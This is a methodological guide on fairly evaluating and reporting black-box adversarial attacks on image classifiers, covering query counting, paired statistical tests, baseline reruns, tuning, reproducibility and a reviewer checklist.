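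One long run usually also gives the results for smaller budgets, but some attacks adapt to the budget. With a budget of 10,000 queries, Square Attack halves the area of its squares after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps, and this schedule scales in proportion to the budget. With 1,000 queries, the attack therefore reaches its smallest squares after 800 steps. At that point, a run with a budget of 10,000 is still using squares 32 times that area. The first 1,000 queries of the longer run therefore show only how the attack performs if it is stopped early. To measure how well it can use a budget of 1,000, the experimenter has to run it again with that budget. The paper should say which method produced each curve.

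### Mean and median distortion

Censoring is less of a problem for decision-based attacks because they produce a distortion whenever they stop, but the choice between the mean and the median still matters. The table shows results by Vo and colleagues on their balanced sets. The RamBoAttack results are for the version that starts with HopSkipJump.

| Dataset and attack | Mean at 25,000 queries | Median at 25,000 | Mean at 50,000 | Median at 50,000 |
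|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 0.674 | 0.499 | 0.399 | 0.319 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.507 | 0.296 | 0.460 | 0.273 |
| CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT | 0.526 | 0.286 | 0.420 | 0.267 |
| CIFAR-10, RamBoAttack | 0.336 | 0.283 | 0.300 | 0.260 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 11.91 | 10.87 | 7.09 | 4.87 |
| ImageNet, Sign-OPT | 14.21 | 9.81 | 7.79 | 5.87 |

On CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack has the worst mean and median at 25,000 queries. At 50,000, it has the best mean of the three older attacks but still the worst median. Doubling the budget reduced its mean by 41% and HopSkipJump's by only 9%. Boundary Attack is slow on most images but keeps making progress, while HopSkipJump does well on most images and gets stuck on some. The standard deviations at 50,000 queries, 0.40 for Boundary Attack and 0.68 for HopSkipJump, fit this explanation.

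RamBoAttack shows why a paper should report both the median and the mean. At 50,000 queries, its median is only 3% lower than Sign-OPT's, but its mean is 29% lower. A reader who saw only the means might expect a large improvement on every image.

On ImageNet at 25,000 queries, HopSkipJump has a lower mean distortion than Sign-OPT but a higher median, whereas at 50,000 both are lower. The ranking again seems to depend on the budget and the summary statistic, but the success rates in the same table cast doubt on the medians. If success means a distortion within a fixed limit, HopSkipJump's 51.4% success rate at 25,000 queries requires a limit of at least its median, 10.87. Sign-OPT's rate of 46.3% requires a limit below its median, 9.81. No single limit can satisfy both conditions.

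At least one of the four numbers must be wrong, unless the two attacks had different limits or different pairs. Swapping the two medians would remove the contradiction, and HopSkipJump would then lead on both measures at 25,000 queries as well. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that the mean and median can disagree, because they all pass this check with their stated limit of 0.3. There too, HopSkipJump leads Sign-OPT on the mean and trails on the median at 25,000 queries, though by small margins.

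Readers can run this check on any paper that reports both medians and success rates. Experimenters can run it before publication to catch swapped rows and numbers left over from an older version of the experiment.

### A minimum set of summaries

For a score-based attack, or a decision-based attack with a fixed distortion limit, a paper should report at least:

- the counting rule, including whether starting points, boundary searches and confirming queries count towards the budget;
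- the number of images and the success rate at several budgets, with the full curve if there is room;
- the budget-charged mean at the largest budget;
- the median over all images, or a statement that it exceeds the budget.

For a decision-based attack that minimises distortion, the paper should report the mean, median and 90th percentile of the distortion at two or more query budgets. The worst tenth of runs exceed the 90th percentile, so it shows the hard cases. If some runs never found a starting point, the paper should report their number alongside these figures.

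The mean over successes is still useful for comparison with older papers that report nothing else. It needs a clear label and the failure rate next to it, so that readers can calculate the budget-charged mean. The expected number of queries per success is worth adding when the attacker can choose freely among many images. Calculating it requires the number of queries each failed run actually used.

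## Comparing two attacks fairly

A new attack may beat an old one because it searches better. It may also win because the experimenter tested it on easier images or gave it better settings, more information or a weaker victim model. Statistical tests can account for luck in the choice of images, but only a well-designed comparison can prevent the other problems.

### Pairing the runs

In a paired comparison, both attacks use the same images, target classes, starting points, victim model and query budget. An image that is hard for both attacks then lowers both success rates without affecting the difference between them.

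In an invented experiment, attacks A and B each run once on the same 1,000 images:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 880 | 30 | 910 |
| A fails | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 892 | 108 | 1,000 |

A succeeds on 91.0% of the images and B on 89.2%. An unpaired test treats these as results from two separate samples. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.910 × 0.090/1,000 + 0.892 × 0.108/1,000) = 1.3 percentage points,

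and the p-value is about 0.18. This means that two equally good attacks would differ by at least 1.8 points in about 18% of such experiments, so the result is weak evidence that A is better.

However, both attacks had the same outcome on 958 of the images, which therefore don't help to tell them apart. McNemar's test uses only the other 42. If the attacks were equally good, each of these images would be as likely to fall to A alone as to B alone. With b images for A alone and c for B alone, the test statistic is

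(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / 42 = 7.7,

which gives a p-value of about 0.006. An exact calculation, which treats the 42 images as coin tosses, gives 0.008 and is the safer choice when b + c is small.

The size of the difference matters as well as the p-value. The difference has a paired standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, or 0.65 points here, so the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.5 to 3.1 points. The unpaired interval runs from −0.8 to 4.4. Without pairing, each attack would need about 4,300 images to reach the same precision. Pairing helps this much because the two attacks mostly succeed on the same images, and it would not help if their results were unrelated.

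One attack may have succeeded on some of the 42 images only because of a lucky seed. This doesn't invalidate the test as long as the random draws are independent across images, since a lucky seed is equally likely to help either attack. But if an attack relies on a trained generator, the test compares only that one generator with the other attack, and a retrained one might do worse.

An experimenter can also use the paired design to plan how many images to use. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level, the test needs roughly 7.8 × D/d² images, where D is the share of images on which the attacks disagree. If D is 4.2%, detecting a difference of 1.8 points takes about 1,000 images, and detecting a difference of one point takes about 3,300. The experimenter can estimate D from a pilot run on a few hundred images.

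Papers rarely publish b and c, but readers can bound their sum from the failure counts. With 90 and 108 failures, the attacks disagree on at least 18 images and at most 198. From the success rates alone, the p-value could therefore be anywhere from far below 0.001 to 0.20.

Failure counts alone are sometimes enough to show that a comparison is inconclusive. In the targeted l2 test by Andriushchenko and colleagues, Bandits failed on 49 of 200 images and SimBA on 51. The exact p-value would be lowest if the attacks disagreed on only two images, and even then it would be 0.5, so these results can't show that either is better. Square Attack failed on 67. Its difference from Bandits could be very strong evidence or fairly weak (a p-value of 0.09), depending on how many failures the two attacks shared. These comparisons assume that the attacks faced the same images and target classes.

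### Resampling whole images

McNemar's test works for success and failure. For query counts and distortions, which often have a few extreme values, the experimenter can use the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data:

1. Draw 1,000 images at random from the 1,000 tested, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each drawn image, take all its results together, from both attacks and every seed and target class.
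3. Calculate the summary for each attack, such as the budget-charged mean, and record the difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Resampling takes no further queries. Drawing all of an image's results together preserves the pairing between A and B and prevents five runs on one image from counting as five images. Drawing A's and B's results separately would lose the benefit of pairing, and drawing runs individually would usually make the interval too narrow.

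The experimenter has to choose the summary first. Even with medians, a paper can compare the two attacks' medians or take the median of the per-image differences, and it should say which it does because the two methods can favor different attacks. Suppose A reaches distortions of 1, 5 and 6 on three images, and B reaches 2, 3 and 7 on the same images. B has the lower median, 3 against 5, but A has lower distortion on two of the three images, so the median of the differences favors A.

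A simpler comparison counts the images on which each attack succeeds with fewer queries. If only one attack succeeds within the budget, the image counts for that attack. In the invented experiment, at least one attack succeeds on 922 images. If A needs fewer queries on 500 of them and B on 422, the p-value is about 0.01. The count doesn't measure how many fewer queries an attack needs.

If an attack never fails on the test images, it never fails in any bootstrap resample either, so the bootstrap interval for its failure rate has zero width. The Wilson interval works better in this case. Resampling images also can't account for the choice of victim model.

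### Many attacks, models and budgets

A results table may contain dozens of comparisons, and some may look convincing by chance. Testing a new attack against five rivals on three models at three budgets gives 45 comparisons. If all the attacks were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. Results on the same images tend to be correlated, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

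Holm's method corrects for this. The experimenter sorts the m p-values, multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. Only the comparisons before that point count as statistically significant. If the invented experiment's p-value of 0.006 were the smallest of 45, it would become 0.27. If the experimenter had named that comparison as the main one before the test, it would need no correction. It is therefore best to choose one rival, one budget and one summary in advance and treat the rest of the table as descriptive.

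Djilani and colleagues' results show how small differences in a large table can mislead. They ran 14 attacks on a smaller and a larger version of two defended architectures, which gives 28 comparisons. SignFlip, a decision-based attack, succeeded slightly less often on the larger ConvNeXt (1.42% against 1.63%) but slightly more often on the larger Swin (1.65% against 1.28%). On 5,000 images, each difference is fewer than twenty images. They reasonably call these differences marginal, but a paper that tested only one of the architectures could have presented its difference as an effect of model size.

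Ranking many attacks raises the same problem. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues includes 29 query-based attacks, which form 406 pairs. If all the attacks were equal, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 20 false differences. One remedy is to rerank all the attacks in each bootstrap resample and report the range of places each one takes. An attack that ranges from first to fourth place should not be called the winner.

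Results on several victim models can't be pooled as if they were independent, because testing the same 1,000 images on five models doesn't give 5,000 independent samples. The experimenter can average A's lead over B across the five models for each image, then resample the images to get a confidence interval for the average lead on those models. For a claim about other models, the sample size is only five. Even if A beat B on all five, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 2/2⁵, or about 0.06.

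### Baselines copied from other papers

A baseline is an older attack that a paper compares with its new one. Reusing the baseline's published result saves queries but carries over any mistakes in the original experiment. Reusing it also usually rules out a paired test, because papers seldom publish per-image results.

The published Bandits code, for example, selected its test images without the standardisation used in training, so it attacked images that the network could recognise even in the wrong format. These images are probably easier than average for the network to classify and therefore harder to attack, which would explain why the fault made Bandits look worse.

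Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected the code and reran it. The last column of the table shows how much of Square Attack's lead over the published Bandits result disappears.

| Norm and victim model | Bandits failure rate, as published | Bandits failure rate, corrected | Square Attack failure rate | Share of the lead that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, VGG-16-BN | 8.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 76% |
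| l2, Inception v3 | 15.5% | 9.8% | 7.1% | 68% |
| l2, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 32% |
| l2, VGG-16-BN | 17.2% | 10.2% | 0.8% | 43% |

Bandits' mean query count on Inception v3 also fell, from 1,858 to 1,486 in the l2 test. Some of these changes may have other causes, such as a different sample of images, but the l-infinity change on VGG-16-BN is too large to be due to chance in sampling. A significance test on the published results would have shown Square Attack's lead to be highly significant, because the fault affected the whole experiment and testing more images would not have removed it.

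Even this careful comparison used some copied results. In the untargeted ImageNet tests, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Bandits, SimBA and SignHunter themselves but took the results of three other attacks from the original papers. For success rates within 200 queries, they got the results for two competing attacks from the designers of those attacks. One set came from 500 images and the other from 10,000, but the main text and the supplement are inconsistent about which set is which. This discrepancy matters little for the comparison with BayesAttack, because Square Attack's success rate was about 20 percentage points higher on every model.

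An experimenter should rerun the baseline, first in its original setting to try to reproduce the published result. If the numbers differ by more than chance can explain, the experimenter should find the cause before comparing the attacks. If the baseline can't be rerun, the experimenter should mark the copied results in the table and not claim a small lead over them.

### Unequal tuning

A fair comparison gives every attack the same opportunity for tuning its settings, such as step size. To judge whether it does, a reader needs to know who tuned each attack, on which images and models, and with how many queries.

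Square Attack's main setting is the share of the image that the first square covers. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues set it to 5% in the l-infinity norm and 10% in the l2 norm for all three victim models, and ran Bandits with its suggested settings. They report that their Square Attack values performed best in tests on ResNet-50, which is one of the three victim models. This gives Square Attack a small advantage on that model, although its results hardly depended on the setting.

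In the l2 test on a defended MNIST network, Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned the competing attacks more than their own Square Attack. They searched over three of Bandits' settings and all of SimBA's, but left Square Attack at its usual 10% setting. At a distortion limit of 2.0, the network's robust accuracy was 80.1% under Bandits, 87.6% under SimBA and 16.7% under Square Attack. Poor tuning of Bandits and SimBA can't easily explain a gap that large.

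The attacks were tuned less evenly in the targeted l2 test on ImageNet. Bandits ran with the settings meant for untargeted attacks, while SimBA's step size was tuned and Square Attack's first square covered 2% of the image instead of 10%. Bandits still had the lowest failure rate, and tuning could only have lowered it.

Settings can also be hard to recover from a paper. In the Square Attack paper, the main text gives a first square covering 80% of the image for the l-infinity attack on defended MNIST networks, but the supplement gives 30% for all MNIST models. Someone who reruns the attack as a baseline might unknowingly use the wrong value.

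It is best to give each attack the same tuning budget on the same images, kept separate from the test images. Trying 20 configurations on 100 images with up to 10,000 queries each takes at most 20 million queries, twice the maximum for a final test on 1,000 images. A real attacker could seldom make that many queries, so tuning on a different network and then keeping the settings fixed is more realistic. Equal budgets still favour attacks with few settings, because 20 trials cover one setting well but five settings poorly. Reporting each attack's results with both default and tuned settings shows how much of one attack's lead over another comes from tuning.

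### Unequal information

An attack may also perform better because it uses more information. Many newer attacks use surrogate models to find promising changes to an input before querying the victim model. Comparing such an attack with one that has no surrogates measures the combined effect of the surrogates and the method.

Suya and colleagues tested how much this matters for ODS-RGF, a score-based attack that uses gradients from four surrogates to choose its search directions. Its designers had compared it with Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way possible. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first prepares an adversarial image on the surrogates and submits it. It runs Square Attack only if that image fails.

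| Attack | Uses the four surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

In the original comparison, ODS-RGF seems to need about half as many queries as the best older attack. When both attacks have the same information, it needs more than ten times as many as the strengthened baseline and succeeds less often. The claim that ODS-RGF was the best attack in this setting therefore does not hold. The idea behind Hybrid-Square came from an attack that Suya and others had published before ODS-RGF appeared. They had some interest in the outcome, but the tenfold difference is too large for that to cast much doubt on the result.

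However, the average of 117 queries is a poor measure of Hybrid-Square's search. If the images on which the surrogates' adversarial examples failed took Square Attack's usual 2,317 queries, they made up only about 5% of the total, and the attack succeeded on the other 95% with its first query. The surrogates probably worked so well because they had learned the same task as the victim model. The advantage could be much smaller against a service trained on private data.

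A baseline that uses less information than the new attack can still be useful. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to services that return only the highest class score. Their version clearly outperformed the one older attack designed for this setting, but SignFlip, which ignores the score, mostly did better than both. Without SignFlip in the comparison, the new attack would have looked like a success. A comparison should therefore include the best attack that uses less information, as well as older attacks modified to use the new attack's extra information.

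Query counts also leave out computing time. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with BayesOpt, which builds a statistical model of earlier answers to choose each query. When both saw only labels, BayesOpt succeeded more often at small query budgets, but RayS succeeded more often in the same computing time. BayesOpt therefore suits an attacker who pays for every query, while RayS suits one who can query freely. In the score-based setting, Square Attack beat BayesOpt on both measures.

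### Victim models that are too easy

If two attacks succeed on nearly every image, comparing their success rates can't show which is better. If both succeed on every image, McNemar's test can't distinguish them, because it relies on images where one attack succeeds and the other fails. Success rates can differ more on adversarially trained models, but the ranking of the attacks can also change.

In *RobustBlack* (December 2024), Djilani and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. For the two attacks that combine surrogates with queries, success rates fell from 89.56% on the ordinary network to 3.56% on the adversarially trained one (TREMBA) and from 81.08% to 2.83% (BASES). Square Attack still succeeded on 16.05% of the images against the adversarially trained network, more than four times TREMBA's rate. With 5,000 images,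 sampling luck can't explain this gap.

Square Attack's result on the ordinary network is less clear. According to the paper's summary, Square Attack's success rate dropped from 79.04% to 16.06%, but elsewhere the paper gives 79% for a limit of 16/255 and a doubled query budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues report 99.7% success on a ResNet-50 at 4/255 within 10,000 queries. A smaller query budget could explain the lower figure, in which case TREMBA's lead on the ordinary network would depend on the budget.

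The choice of surrogates can reverse the ranking on defended models as well. Against Swin-L, one of the most robust networks in the study, Square Attack succeeded on 8.65% of the images and BASES, with ordinary surrogates, on 1.26%. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES robust surrogates, its success rate rose to 12.55%. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the same change reduced the success rate of BASES from 81.08% to 17.94%. A report on a surrogate-based attack should therefore give results for both kinds of surrogate, because an attacker may not know how the victim model was trained.

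A comparison should include several kinds of defence, not only the highest entry on a leaderboard, because a model that resists white-box attacks can still be vulnerable to black-box ones. One ensemble of a robust and an ordinary network ranked second for robustness to AutoAttack's white-box attacks, yet several black-box attacks succeeded on it more often than on networks with much simpler defences. Djilani and colleagues suspect that this is because its ordinary network resembles the surrogate models.

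### What unified benchmarks fix

A unified benchmark runs many attacks through one program with the same images, preprocessing, victim models and query counter. BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues, does this for both untargeted and targeted attacks, each in the l2 and l-infinity norms. Its victims include two adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. Because the attacks share most of their code, a fault like the one in Bandits' image selection would at least affect all of them. Researchers can also add a new attack without rebuilding every baseline.

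The shared settings can also distort the comparison. Zheng and colleagues run most attacks in both norms, including some designed for only one, so a poor result may reflect the adaptation. SignHunter, for example, changes every pixel value by the same amount, which suits the l-infinity norm but prevents it from concentrating its changes on a few important pixels. To stay within an l2 limit of ε on an image with d values, it can change each value by only ε/√d. On MNIST, with 784 values and a limit of 2.0, this is 0.07 of the brightness range. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested attacks on the defended MNIST network, SignHunter left a robust accuracy of 95.9%, the highest of any attack in the test.

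The overall rankings also compare attacks that have different amounts of information. Zheng and colleagues rank CISA first among decision-based attacks and MCG first among score-based ones, and both use surrogates. They also report results by category, where RayS and Square Attack lead among the random searches. Someone choosing a baseline for an attack without surrogates should use the category results, since losing to MCG would be weak evidence about the quality of the new search.

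Running every attack with the default settings from its paper is another compromise. It prevents the benchmark's operators from favouring one attack, but it doesn't give each attack an equal chance on a new victim model, because the defaults may suit the older networks and larger query budgets for which the attack's designers chose them.

AttackBench, published by Cinà, Rony and colleagues in 2024, addresses similar problems for gradient-based white-box attacks. It limits the number of forward and backward passes each attack may use, and scores each attack by how close its distortions come to the best that any tested attack found. Adding a stronger attack can therefore lower the scores of all the others. AttackBench also compares different implementations of the same attack, some of which perform much worse than others. In a 2025 follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, members of the team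 again warn about mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets.

An experimenter should check that a benchmark's version of a baseline reproduces the original paper's result, in the same norm and at the same budget, before relying on it. They can then run the baseline with the benchmark's default settings and again after the same tuning as the new attack. If the new attack leads only when the baseline uses the default settings, its advantage probably comes from the settings.

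## Reporting and releasing the experiment

Another research group can check a published attack in three ways. Recomputing the tables requires only the result of each run and the script that summarised the results. Rerunning the attack on the same images requires the code, the victim model and every choice that affected a run. Testing whether the conclusion holds for new images and models requires knowing how the experimenters chose the images, target classes and settings, so that the group can choose new ones in the same way.

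| Item | What to release | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source images | Each image's identifier and a checksum of its pixels after preprocessing | A rerun uses other images, or the same images resized differently |
| Selection rule | The pool, the sampling rule and the treatment of misclassified images | Nobody can draw a comparable new sample |
| Targets and starts | The target class and starting image for each source image | Different draws make two attacks look unequal |
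| Victim model | The weights, their checksum and the number format | A rerun attacks a different network with the same name |
| Software | The exact code version, all library versions, the batch size and the type of graphics card | The same seed gives different results |
| Settings | Every value used, the other values tried and the images used for tuning | Nobody can tell whether the attack suits only its test images |
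| Seeds | The master seed and the rule that gives each run its own seed | Nobody can repeat a single run |
| Results | One line per run | Nobody can check the averages or pair the attacks |
| Final images | Files in the format that an attacker would submit | Some successes may disappear when someone saves the image |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anything in the file changes. Checksums are useful because names are often ambiguous. For example, torchvision, the library from which Gupta and colleagues loaded most of their models, offers two sets of ResNet-50 weights, with ImageNet accuracies of about 76% and 81% and different resizing rules. If a paper names only "ResNet-50 from torchvision", readers can't tell which network was attacked.

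The release should also include the victim model's scores on the unaltered source images. Another group can recompute these scores in a few minutes. If its scores differ from the released ones by more than rounding error, the group learns that the weights or the preprocessing are wrong before running the attack.

### One line for each run

The log should have one line per run, listing the attack, its settings, the victim model, the source image, the target class, the starting image and the seed. Each line should also include the outcome, the number of queries at the first success, the total number of queries and the final distortion, plus the distortion at each reported query budget if the attack is decision-based. A study of ten attacks on five networks, with 1,000 images and two runs per image, has 100,000 runs, so at 300 bytes a line its log takes 30 megabytes.

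Without such a log, readers have to guess where a number came from. Gupta and colleagues write that their results are averages over three seeds, on 500 images. A single run on 500 images gives a success rate that is a multiple of 0.2%, so its first decimal is even. The mean of three runs, rounded to one decimal, would end in an odd digit about two thirds of the time, unless the runs usually had the same number of successes. All 20 of STROKE's success rates below 100% in the main ImageNet table end in an even digit, so they look much more like single runs, or medians of three runs, than means.

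The same paper includes a rerun of Patch-RS, an older attack that changes one patch of the image. Its reported success rate on ResNet-50 is 92.43%, which is impossible with 500 images and three seeds, since 1,386 successes in 1,500 runs give 92.40% and 1,387 give 92.47%. The Patch-RS program may have skipped some images, in which case the two attacks weren't tested on the same set. STROKE's lead of six points may well be real, but readers would need a log to check this and whether any images were skipped.

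A log also helps when a paper contains several results for the same experiment. For one setting of their diffusion attack against ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues list accuracies of 13.5%, 13.9% and 12.8% in three tables, and a mean of 14.5% over three seeds. They explain that two of the tables report separate runs. The results could differ because of the random seeds, but the timings in the paper come from two types of graphics card, so the hardware may have differed too. A run number next to each result would let readers look up the seed and hardware in the log.

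The final images can show problems that the log does not. Chen and colleagues also tested Latent-HSJA, a version of HopSkipJump that searches in an image generator's internal representation. The victim model's accuracy was 37.9% after 360 queries per image and 45.2% after 7,200, so the attack seemed to get worse with a larger budget. The extra queries had moved the images closer to the source, and many returned to their original class when saved with 8 bits per colour.

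### Why a seed is not enough

Even with a fixed seed, the result depends on which random numbers each run receives and on what the program does with them.

In STROKE, the number of rectangles the attack adds to an image can depend on the other images in the batch. The attack first adds rectangles to each image, then switches to only replacing existing ones when the covered area, averaged over the whole batch, reaches a threshold (or when it reaches a limit on the number of rectangles). Suppose the threshold is 2%, the images measure 224 by 224 pixels, and the rectangles measure 24 by 2 pixels and don't overlap. An image attacked alone gets up to 21 rectangles before the switch. But if half of the images in a batch succeed after five rectangles, their covered area stays at about 0.5%, so the other half must reach 3.5% to bring the average up to 2%, which takes 37 rectangles per image.

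A different batch size can therefore change how much of a hard image the attack covers, even with the same seed. If another group reran only the images on which STROKE had failed, each image would get fewer rectangles than before, and the attack would look weaker. Gupta and colleagues accurately call their area limits "nominal", but reproducing their results would require knowing which images were in each batch.

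Software updates can have similar effects. A new library version may resize images slightly differently or turn the same random numbers into different directions. Giving each run its own seed protects against changes in run order, including those from parallel execution, but not against these software changes. Gupta and colleagues ran the victim models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, so a rerun in the usual 32-bit format will also get slightly different scores from the first query on.

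The experimenter can deal with most of this by releasing a container, a file that packages the program with the exact libraries it used. The experimenter can also publish the complete list of queries and answers for one or two images, so that if a rerun gives a different result, the other group can find the first query at which the two runs diverge.

Some attacks hardly need a random seed. The decision-based attack in *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) always starts by raising every pixel value by the same amount, then reverses the change in one block of values after another. The published algorithm has no random draws. Wang and colleagues describe GreedyPixel's updates as deterministic, but the attack uses a surrogate network to calculate the order in which it visits the pixels, so another group needs that network's weights to rerun it.

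Even for a deterministic attack, a written description can't replace the code. To compare two directions, ADBA looks for a distance at which only one of them changes the label. Suppose both change it at distance 1 and neither does at 0.5. According to the paper's main text, the attack should next try 0.75, halfway between the two. But in the pseudocode, the lines that update the distance and the search range are in the wrong order, so the attack would try 0.25 instead. If the label changes only once along each direction, neither direction can succeed at 0.25 after failing at 0.5. Someone who implemented the pseudocode would get a worse attack and might report it as a weak baseline. The paper links to its code, so readers can check which order the program uses.

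### Released images, models and benchmarks

Vo and colleagues released the code for their attack, the test samples and the evaluation sets from their study. Other researchers can run a new decision-based attack on the same pairs of source and starting images without repeating the search for hard cases. They should still draw some new pairs, because the released hard sets came from the failures of particular attacks.

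RobustBench offers shared images and models. Djilani and colleagues, for example, used its list of 5,000 ImageNet images. When Croce and colleagues described the benchmark, its library gave access to more than 80 defended models, and researchers could run the standard evaluation with a single function call. The maintainers also evaluate each submitted model themselves, which can reveal mistakes that the designers' own code would repeat.

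The leaderboard accepts only models whose calculations have no random component. Croce and colleagues explain that a randomised model may classify the same image differently from one run to the next, which changes even the definition of robust accuracy. This rule makes results easier to reproduce, but it excludes the noisy defences on which query-based attacks are hardest to judge. The leaderboard also ranks defences, not attacks, so someone with a new attack would mainly use it as a source of images and victim models.

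Zheng and colleagues published the code for BlackboxBench, which covers query-based black-box attacks, and a leaderboard based on 14,950 evaluations. Each evaluation ran one attack against one model on one dataset with fixed settings. Chen and colleagues adapted six attacks from this code and listed their settings under the names that BlackboxBench uses. Readers can therefore check the code to see exactly what each setting does, which a description such as "step size" often leaves unclear.

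### What three recent papers report

The table below describes the experiments in three attack papers from 2026. It is only an illustration, since three papers can't show what is typical of the field.

| | Chen and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 from a public ImageNet set, including some that the model already misclassifies | 500 from ImageNet, all classified correctly | 200 in the main test |
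| Target classes | None (untargeted) | One random target per image in the targeted tests | None (untargeted) |
| Start | The source image, partly turned into noise | The source image | Patterned noise; other starts for the older attacks |
| Repeats | Three seeds for one of the six attacks | Three seeds, according to the text | One result per attack and budget in the main table |
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation across seeds | None | None in the main table |
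| Code | No link | No link | A link, with the release promised for later |

Chen and colleagues use a public image set and list their settings in detail, so another group could reimplement the attack and test it on the same images. Gupta and colleagues describe a fixed set of 500 images but don't list them, so a rerun would probably use different ones. Nobody can recompute either paper's averages without the results of individual runs.

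All three could have added confidence intervals to account for the choice of images, which would have required no extra queries. The intervals would be most useful for Liu and colleagues, whose main test has the fewest images, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Papers also define their metrics differently. Chen and colleagues report the victim model's accuracy after the attack. Their eleven main networks misclassified 10.6% of the images on average before any attack, so an accuracy of 12.1% afterward means that the attack lowered it by 77 points, not 88. Readers can make this correction because the paper also reports accuracy on unaltered images.

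Gupta and colleagues usefully state which baseline results they copied from an earlier paper and which they obtained by rerunning the attacks. They also list results for several rectangle sizes, which show that they didn't use the best one in their main comparison. On ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 99.4% of the images with rectangles of 18 by 2 pixels, and on 98.4% with the 24-by-2 rectangles they chose.

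### What to cut when computing time is short

Vo and colleagues' experiments took more than 1,800 hours (about 75 days) on two graphics cards, though a footnote in the same paper gives more than 1,700 hours. Few groups can run experiments that long for every new attack.

A paper that only compares average performance can first cut the exhaustive test on CIFAR-10, which took about a third of that time. At the same speed, the balanced set would take about six hours. Vo and colleagues needed the exhaustive test to find where the hard cases were.

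In the seed study by Chen and colleagues, the four settings together took 55 seconds per image on ResNet-50 with one of their graphics cards. If the other ten networks were about as fast, all three seeds took around 500 hours on one such card. At that speed, repeating each setting once with a new seed on 200 images would have added only about 34 hours to the main experiment, and that is usually enough to estimate the variation between seeds.

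Experiments that test the parts of an attack can also use fewer images and a single network, as long as the paper doesn't draw conclusions from small differences in their results.

Copying baseline results from older papers is a worse way to save time, and may not save much. Gupta and colleagues measured 0.77 seconds per image for Patch-RS and 22.5 seconds for IMPACT, an attack that combines several irregular patches. If the time per query were the same in all twelve settings of their main comparison, rerunning 500 images in every setting would take less than five hours for Patch-RS and about 210 hours for IMPACT. An experimenter could reasonably rerun Patch-RS in full and IMPACT on 100 random images, which would reduce IMPACT's time to about 42 hours.

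A partial rerun by Gupta and colleagues shows why copied results are worth checking. For Patch-RS on the ViT-B/16 network, with patches covering 2% of the image, the copied result is a 91.8% success rate with an average of 1,524 queries. In the rerun, the attack succeeded on 94.3% of the images but needed an average of 2,915 queries. Gupta and colleagues call their reruns broadly consistent with the earlier results. This is fair for the success rate but not for the query count, which nearly doubled.

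The paper's conclusion depends on the number of images in the main comparison, the second victim model and the rerun of the strongest baseline, so these are the last things to cut. Dropping the log would save almost nothing.

### A model results paragraph

The paragraph below uses the invented comparison of attacks A and B from the previous section, with some further invented results.

> Attacks A and B each ran once on the same 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one per class, all of which ResNet-50 classifies correctly. Both attacks were untargeted, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, including those for starting points and confirmation. Attack A succeeded on 910 images (91.0%, 95% interval 89.1–92.6%) and B on 892 (89.2%, 87.1–91.0%). Only A succeeded on 30 images and only B on 12, so A led by 1.8 percentage points (0.5–3.1; exact McNemar test, p = 0.008). This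 was the main comparison in the study plan, which was written before the test. With each failure counted as 10,000 queries, A needed 1,810 queries on average and B 2,120, a difference of 310 (bootstrap interval 170–450). The medians over all images were 240 for A and 310 for B. In a second run on 300 of the images with new seeds, the outcome changed for nine images with A and ten with B. Tuning for each attack covered 20 settings on 100 separate images. On ViT-B/16, A led by only 0.4 points (−0.9 to 1.7), so its advantage may be specific to ResNet-50. The release contains the code, the image list, the final images and one line for each run.

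The paragraph has about 200 words, so it would fit in most papers. It gives the counts as well as the percentages so readers can calculate their own intervals, and it includes the weaker result on the second network.

### A checklist for reviewers

- Does the paper say how the experimenters chose the images, how many they attacked, and what they did with images the model already misclassified?
- Did all attacks face the same images, target classes and starting points?
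- Can a reader identify the exact weights, preprocessing and number format of the victim model?
- Do all attacks have the same information about the victim model? If not, does the comparison include a baseline with the same information as the new attack?
- Who tuned each attack, on which images, and how many settings did they try?
- Does the query count include starting points, boundary searches, rejected candidates and confirming queries?
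- Do the averages include failed runs, and what query count does a failure get?
- Does the paper give results at several query budgets?
- Is there a confidence interval for the difference between the attacks, based on paired results?
- Does each plus-or-minus figure come from seeds, images or retrained models, and does the paper say which?
- Do restarts count towards the budget, and did every attack get the same number?
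- If the victim model gives random answers, did the experimenters test the final images again?
- Did the experimenters rerun the baselines? If they copied any results, does the table mark them?
- Could the stated number of images produce the printed percentages, and do the medians agree with the success rates?
- Can readers download the code, the image list, the target classes, the starting images and one line per run, or does the paper only promise them?
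- Does the conclusion go beyond the models, datasets and budgets in the test?
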